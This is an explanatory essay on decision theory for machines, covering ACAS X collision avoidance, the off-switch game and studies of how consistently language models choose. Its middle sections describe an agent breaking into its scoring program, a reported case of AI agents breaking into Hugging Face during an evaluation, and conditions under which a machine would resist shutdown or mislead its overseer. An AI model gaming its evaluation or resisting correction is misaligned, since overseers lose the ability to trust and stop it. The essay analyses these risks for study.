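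A US bill introduced after the crash would require regulators to mandate wider use of ACAS Xa and develop a standard for ACAS Xr, according to AVweb's *ALERT Act Aviation Safety Bill Introduced in U.S. House*. In November 2026, House and Senate lawmakers agreed on rules for equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions but were still negotiating over military aviation (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

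### Do autonomous systems need a theory of good decisions?

The designers of ACAS X could describe an encounter with five variables, but nobody can do that for everything a general-purpose AI system might face. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) concludes that such a system needs a theoretical foundation. The system's designers can't test every situation in advance, so to trust it in a new one, they need to understand why its way of choosing leads to good decisions. That requires a precise account of what a good decision is.

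Passing a test doesn't guarantee that a system will work in other conditions. In 2002, researchers used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used tracks on its motherboard as a radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. It passed the test, but it would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

The expected utility formula requires an agent to know what *would* happen if it took each act. A computer program with a given input will take only one of them. To choose, it must still work out what would follow from the others, which it can't directly observe. The designers of ACAS X avoided this problem by supplying probabilities for the results of every piece of advice in every state, including advice the system never gives in that state.

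An agent that has to work out these probabilities for itself can go wrong. Soares and Fallenstein imagine one that will almost certainly take the worse of two acts, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had damaged it. If it asks what is probably true given that it takes the better act, it concludes that it has been damaged, so the better act looks bad. Its expectations mislead it even though it isn't certain what it will do, so an agent can't avoid this error just by treating every act as possible until it has finished choosing.

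Other people can exploit such errors if they can read the agent's code. Suppose a trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether the scandal will happen and can predict the program perfectly. She asks it for $100 million only if there will be no scandal and the program will pay, or there will be a scandal and the program won't pay. Once the program receives the request, paying is therefore good evidence that there will be no scandal, but does nothing to prevent one.

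| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Receives the request, loses $100 million | No request, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | No request, loses nothing | Receives the request, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Evidential decision theory recommends paying the blackmailer once the request arrives. Soares and Fallenstein describe a different kind of blackmail that works on someone who follows causal decision theory, and they think neither theory is an adequate standard for machines.

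However, designers choose a program's policy before anyone reads its code. At that stage, as before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, the rival theories largely agree, and each gives designers a reason to make the program refuse blackmail. So designers may not need to settle the whole dispute to protect a program from blackmailers. They would still have to settle it for predictions that don't depend on the code they install.

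A more practical objection is that developers don't write today's AI agents from a theory of decisions. They train neural networks on large amounts of text and then reward them for good results. Even with a complete theory, developers wouldn't know how to set the billions of numbers inside such a network. Researchers have to test whether trained models choose consistently.

As with people, the standard for judging a machine's acts need not be the procedure the machine uses to choose them. ACAS X does most of its optimising before the aircraft takes off, and in flight it mainly looks up costs and averages them. TCAS doesn't calculate expected costs, but researchers can score both systems by how many near collisions they prevent and how many alerts they give. Soares and Fallenstein accept that nobody could run their ideal procedure, but they want it as a standard for judging procedures that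 people can run.

Such a standard can help with trained systems too. Katz and colleagues describe neural networks that imitate the ACAS X table in less memory. Researchers can check mathematically whether, for example, a network will always advise climbing when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below, but only because they know what the right advice is.

Soares and Fallenstein are right that testing alone is not enough for machines that will meet new situations. But ACAS X shows that a theory doesn't remove the need to anticipate those situations. Its designers didn't have to write a rule for each state, but they still had to decide what to include in the model, and the system did worse on the parallel approaches they had left out.

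### A better optimiser with the wrong goal

Designers can also get the penalties wrong. Suppose the penalty for a collision should be 10,000, but someone enters 1,000. In one encounter, the risk of a collision is 0.0006 without an alert and 0.0001 with one.

| | Cost according to the system | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.6 | 6 |
| Alert | 1.1 | 2 |

A system that perfectly minimises the cost it was given will always stay silent here, at a true cost of 6. A system that makes the same calculation but does the opposite 20% of the time will alert in those cases. Its average true cost is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, so removing its errors would raise the true cost to 6.

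A stronger optimiser can also find ways to satisfy the stated goal that its designers never considered. Suppose an agent's goal is to get a high score on a test of useful work:

| What the agent does | Score | Value to its designers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work | 70 | 70 |
| Exploits a flaw in the questions | 80 | 20 |
| Breaks into the scoring program | 100 | −200 |

An agent that aims for a high score is useful when it can get one only by doing the work. If it can also break into the scoring program, it will do that instead, pursuing the same goal more successfully. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

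The axioms of expected utility permit such a goal, just as they permit caring only about bottle tops. The designers have to correct the goal itself or build a machine that takes into account that its goal may be wrong.

### When a machine should let itself be switched off

One proposal is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this idea using the off-switch game, in which a machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to stop it.

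Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the act being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, and stopping is worth 0. If the human knows what the act is worth, they will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Deferring to the human therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

If U is the value of the act, deferring to such a human is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as large as both 0 and the average of U. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, even though nobody has programmed it to value obedience. The human's decision is useful to the machine in the same way that free evidence is useful to any expected utility maximiser.

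The result changes if the human makes mistakes or the machine is more confident. The last column assumes that the human makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whether the act is good or bad.

| Probability that the act is good | Act | Stop | Defer to a human who is always right | Defer to a human who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 |
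| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

If the machine assigns a probability of 0.9 to the act being good, it should defer to a human who is always right but not to one who is wrong a fifth of the time. If it is certain that the act is good, it gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect human, so any delay or effort is a reason not to ask.

The argument also assumes that the machine has the same goals as the human. If its goals differ, the human's decision to stop it may give it no information about what it should do, and the off switch is only an obstacle. The argument further assumes that the machine cannot gain by misleading the human, who could otherwise approve an act without knowing what it involves.

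The machine's probabilities also have to be reasonable. If the act is good with probability 0.6 but the machine assigns this probability 1, it will calculate an expected gain of 10 from acting, when the true expected value is −2. It therefore stops deferring to people when it is confident and wrong about what they want, which is when they most need to be able to stop it. Uncertainty about the goal helps only if the machine gives enough probability to the possibility that turns out to be true.

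In some situations, people should defer to the machine instead. Aviation procedures tell pilots to follow a collision avoidance system's instructions even when an air traffic controller says otherwise, because the controller may not have better information than the system in the last seconds before a collision.

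## Tests of language models as decision-makers

Engineers can check why ACAS X told a crew to climb by looking at its table of expected costs. A language model, which learns to produce text from many examples, has no such table. Researchers have to offer it choices and check whether its answers are consistent, much as psychologists do with people. They can ask it far more questions than any person would put up with, and it doesn't remember its earlier answers unless the researchers include them in the next question.

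### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". Because a model's answers can vary, they asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders.

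They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their method, an outcome's utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x has a mean 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict choices, the more consistent the model is.

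The utilities fit the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also checked sets of three outcomes for cyclic preferences. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of these sets, but the largest models produced cycles in fewer than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes.

Some questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, had no list of options. On these, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore helped predict open-ended choices too, but left many of them unexplained.

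### Order and randomness

Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with this by pooling the answers from both orders, which gives different results from checking whether a choice survives the swap. The numbers here are invented:

| Model | Picks x when x is first | Picks x when x is second | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly prefers x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
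| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Slightly prefers x but leans towards the first option | 90% | 40% | 65% |

After pooling, the second model looks indifferent and the third seems to mildly prefer x. But the most common answer from each of these models changes when the order changes.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that most models they tested strongly preferred a bet with known chances to one with unknown chances. Olmo3-7B Instruct seemed to have no preference, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

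Randomness can also create inconsistencies. Suppose a model prefers x to y, y to z and x to z, but gives the opposite answer to each question 20% of the time. If researchers ask each question once, the chance of a cycle is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

If researchers ask a model each question many times and take the majority answer, the cycles in its preferences disappear. They can also turn off the randomness in its answers, but then they can't see how close each choice was.

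People's choices also vary, and psychologists have statistical tests for whether such choices could come from transitive preferences. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied these tests to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models generally satisfied transitivity, and all the violations came from versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions.

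### Testing the four axioms

In January 2026, Tak and colleagues reported tests of all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families:

| Axiom | Questions | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same two options in both orders | The choice changes with the order, or the model says it can't compare them |
| Transitivity | All three pairings of three options | The choices form a cycle |
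| Continuity | A certain $20, or a chance p of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 | The model switches between the options more than once |
| Independence | Two lotteries, then both mixed with the same third lottery | The preference reverses |

Violations of the axioms were widespread among models that answered immediately. Models that first wrote out their reasoning ("thinking mode") satisfied the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues compared Qwen3 with thinking on and off, and the thinking version of Olmo3 with the ordinary one. They conclude that models without thinking often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

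For Continuity and Independence, however, the researchers told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so the questions had right answers. The gamble in the continuity test is worth 10 + 20p dollars on average, so the model should switch once, at p = 0.5. A model that switches back and forth has made an arithmetic mistake or misread the question, much like the people who chose the smaller amount in Oprea's riskless tasks. The Independence test can't show whether a model would follow Independence if it were free to care about certainty, as Allais thought people reasonably could.

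In a separate set of choices between a certain sum and a gamble, the models had no such instruction. When they answered without thinking, their choices often barely depended on which option was worth more on average. When Qwen3-4B thought first, it switched sharply from one option to the other at the point where the two were worth the same on average. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study with a similar contrast, in which models chose almost perfectly when they reasoned first but sometimes ignored probabilities completely when they didn't.

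Thinking did not remove every inconsistency. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the lowest price at which it would sell items such as a mug or a notebook and the highest price it would pay for them. On average it would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89. A trader could buy an item from the model, sell it back, and make $2.72 each time. People usually make the opposite error, the endowment effect, which can make them miss a good trade but doesn't let a trader exploit them in this way.

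The written reasoning also shows that answers are hard to interpret. Asked to choose between receiving $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B wrote at length that an AI can't receive money, that "indifferent" might therefore be correct, and that the user might be testing whether it realised this. It eventually chose $30. Another model could answer differently because it interpreted the question differently, even if both would pick the larger amount for a user.

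### Why the two studies disagree

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues found that large models mostly choose as if they had a utility function, while in *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak and colleagues found widespread violations. The results differ partly because the two papers tested different models. Mazeika and colleagues based their conclusion on their largest models and found many more inconsistencies in the small ones. Tak and colleagues mostly tested small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, though they also tested a Llama model with 70 billion. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, cite a study of how models trade money against inconvenience, which also found that smaller and older models were less consistent.

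The studies also count errors differently. Tak and colleagues treat a model that always picks the first option as violating completeness, but Mazeika and colleagues would record it as indifferent. For lotteries, Tak and colleagues count every reversal as a failure, whereas Mazeika and colleagues measure the average gap between a lottery's utility and the expected utility of its prizes. That gap can shrink a lot while the model still reverses some preferences.

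The results are compatible. Larger models rank outcomes more consistently once we average out noise and order effects, even when they answer with a single letter. Small models fail stricter tests, but do better if they reason first. Someone would have to run both tests on the same models to find out how much of the difference is due to the models and how much to the scoring.

### Wording still matters in newer models

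*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, September 2026) tested whether wording matters less in the newest models, as it should if size and reasoning make a model's preferences stable. Twelve models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, chose between a standard and a premium version of the same product. A sentence before each choice presented the purchase as either a pleasure or a practical task.

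Every model was more likely to choose the premium version when the purchase sounded like a pleasure, on average more than twice as likely. Neither greater model size nor written reasoning reliably reduced the effect, and reasoning sometimes increased it.

Some of these effects may be sensible. A buyer who is replacing something and doesn't want to overpay has told the model to care about price, so it should choose the cheaper version. The payment method is a better test, because the buyer keeps any unspent balance whether they pay with a gift card or from a bank account. It had the smallest effect, but the gift card still raised the share of premium choices by 36%. Money on a gift card is a little less useful than cash, which might justify a small difference, but probably not one that large.

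With quality held fixed, doubling the price of the premium version relative to the standard one lowered the share choosing it by an average of 15 percentage points, so the models weren't choosing at random. A model can respond sensibly to price and quality under one wording and still give a different answer when the wording changes.

Similar choices don't prove that models and people choose in the same way. Sun and colleagues tested a theory that people who see a purchase as a pleasure focus less on price and more on quality. Only 26% of the model and wording combinations that the researchers could analyse showed both changes.

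### Copying a bias with a warning label

Language models learn from text in which people describe their own choices, including bad ones. In *Mimicry Without Understanding* (August 2026), Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct copy people even when the models have good reason not to. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that a Tenit and a Tana were worth exactly the same but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a certain sum in one currency and a coin toss for 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

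Both models chose the certain sum more often when it was in the currency people liked. They chose it less often as that choice became more expensive, especially when the sum was 5, half of what the coin toss would pay.

Favouring a popular currency might be reasonable, because its popularity could signal a hidden advantage. In a second experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the two currencies equally would also prefer 12 to 11, so this choice is no evidence that people like Tenits better. The models still favoured the "preferred" currency.

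Other experiments concerned loss aversion, the extra weight that people give to losses in prospect theory. Researchers measure it with a number λ, which is 1 for someone who weighs losses and gains equally. The models read one of three research reviews, which put people's average λ at 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07, and then decided whether to accept various coin tosses. For a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5, the gain minus the weighted loss is

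6 − 1.96 × 5 = −3.80 or 6 − 1.07 × 5 = 0.65,

so someone with the first λ would refuse it and someone with the last would accept. The coin toss is worth 50 cents on average.

The models showed more loss aversion when a review reported more of it, even if the text explicitly called it a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih worry that research on biases could therefore spread those biases to language models.

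However, the instructions were to answer using only the information provided, which a model could reasonably take as a request to answer as the people in the review would. The experiment shows that calling a pattern a bias doesn't stop these models from reproducing it. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if a user mentioned the same research and asked for the best decision. Both models date from 2024, before thinking modes became common.

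Models can also have a stronger bias than the people they learned from. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models with people on moral dilemmas and found that the models usually favoured inaction, showing a stronger omission bias than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice on the same dilemma. Someone hesitant to vaccinate a child may become more hesitant after asking such a model for advice.

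### Consistent choices from inaccurate probabilities

A model can follow the expected utility rule and still choose badly if its probabilities are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families a series of nine contracts to solve programming problems. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost $1 if it failed, and got nothing if it declined. Before each decision it stated its chance of success.

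Barkan and colleagues chose the problems so that each model had a 50% chance of solving the next one. A model that knew which ones it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract, while one that accepted every contract would break even.

The models decided roughly as expected utility theory recommends, given the chances they stated. With such simple payoffs, this requires little more than accepting contracts above some minimum chance of success and declining the rest. An agent that cares only about its average earnings should set the minimum at 0.5, and a cautious one should set it higher.

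But every model overestimated its chances, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a model thinks it has a 0.8 chance of success when the true chance is 0.4:

| | Chance of success | Average result of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| According to the model | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 = +$0.60 |
| In fact | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −$0.20 |

Accepting is the right conclusion from the model's own estimate, and it loses money.

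Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It hadn't become better at telling which problems it could solve, and its stated chances of success fell only a little, so it had mostly become more cautious. GPT 4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as before, and its average profit stayed near zero. None of the models fully corrected its overconfidence.

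Barkan and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for these contracts, because a model could otherwise solve the problem before stating its chance of success. They allowed it in another experiment, in which ten models worked through multi-step software tasks and updated their estimates along the way. The reasoning models predicted their success no better than the others, although reasoning had helped models satisfy the axioms in Tak and colleagues' tests. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed.

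### Falling short of the best answer

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, June 2026) measures how far a model's answers fall short of the best ones by a given standard. For one set of conversations, a second model scored each answer against one that people had preferred, giving 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 0.59, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose answers stood in for ideal reasoning, averaged 0.71.

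They found such gaps in many models and tasks. Longer reasoning narrowed the gaps, with diminishing returns, and so did combining several attempts at the same question.

Qian and He call the gap irrationality, but it also includes a lack of skill. In mathematics, for example, they count every wrong answer as a departure from perfect reasoning, even if the problem was too hard for the model. Their measure is closer to Bernheim's idea of an improvable choice than to a test of the axioms. It can detect answers that are consistent but poor, but only if there is a reliable way to score them.

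### Using consistency to test and train models

In *Revealed Rationality*, the MIT economist Andrews (2026) proposes a way to test language models without knowing the right answers. The method uses representation theorems, which state that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if they maximise some objective. Savage's theorem is one, but it requires preferences over every conceivable act, so Andrews uses theorems that apply to a finite list of answers. If a model's answers pass the test, no other test of the same answers can show that they violate that standard of rationality.

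The simplest version tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent. Suppose a model gives a 0.6 probability of rain tomorrow and a 0.5 probability of no rain. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets receives $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains, for a guaranteed profit of 10 cents on $2 of bets, or 5 cents per dollar. This profit per dollar can serve as a penalty in training. It is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent, and it can be calculated without knowing whether it rained.

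The second version tests spending. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bread on each of two days:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What the model buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| Day 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

On each day, the model could have bought the other day's basket and had $2 left. Its choices therefore rank each basket above the other, which is impossible under any utility function that always increases with quantity. The contradiction would disappear if we ignored any alternative that cost at least 80% of the budget. The model therefore scores 0.8, where 1 is perfectly consistent, for a penalty of 0.2.

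In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on tasks like this, better than people. But Andrews points out that their tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets, and tasks with more goods and budgets give a model more chances to make inconsistent choices.

A third version tests beliefs and preferences together by having a model divide money among assets that pay off in different states of the world. A model could state consistent probabilities and spend consistently on groceries, yet fail to use those probabilities when it invests.

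Andrews cites evidence that training can make models more consistent. In 2023 Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson made a model's probabilities more consistent by training it on its own output. In 2025 Nikhil Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, and its forecasts also became more consistent with each other, although the training didn't aim at this. Andrews does not report a trial of the full method.

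Consistency alone doesn't make a model a good decision-maker. Andrews warns that the beliefs and goals of a perfectly consistent model "could be terrible". A model that treats one outcome as certain in every question has an inconsistency penalty of zero, however often it is wrong. Developers who trained only on this penalty could end up with such a model.

Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily improve its goals. Mazeika and colleagues analyzed how GPT-4o's choices traded off lives in different countries, and found that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. They note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly. Training GPT-4o to be more consistent could remove that conflict, but the training would not penalize the model for defending the ten-to-one ratio instead of giving it up.
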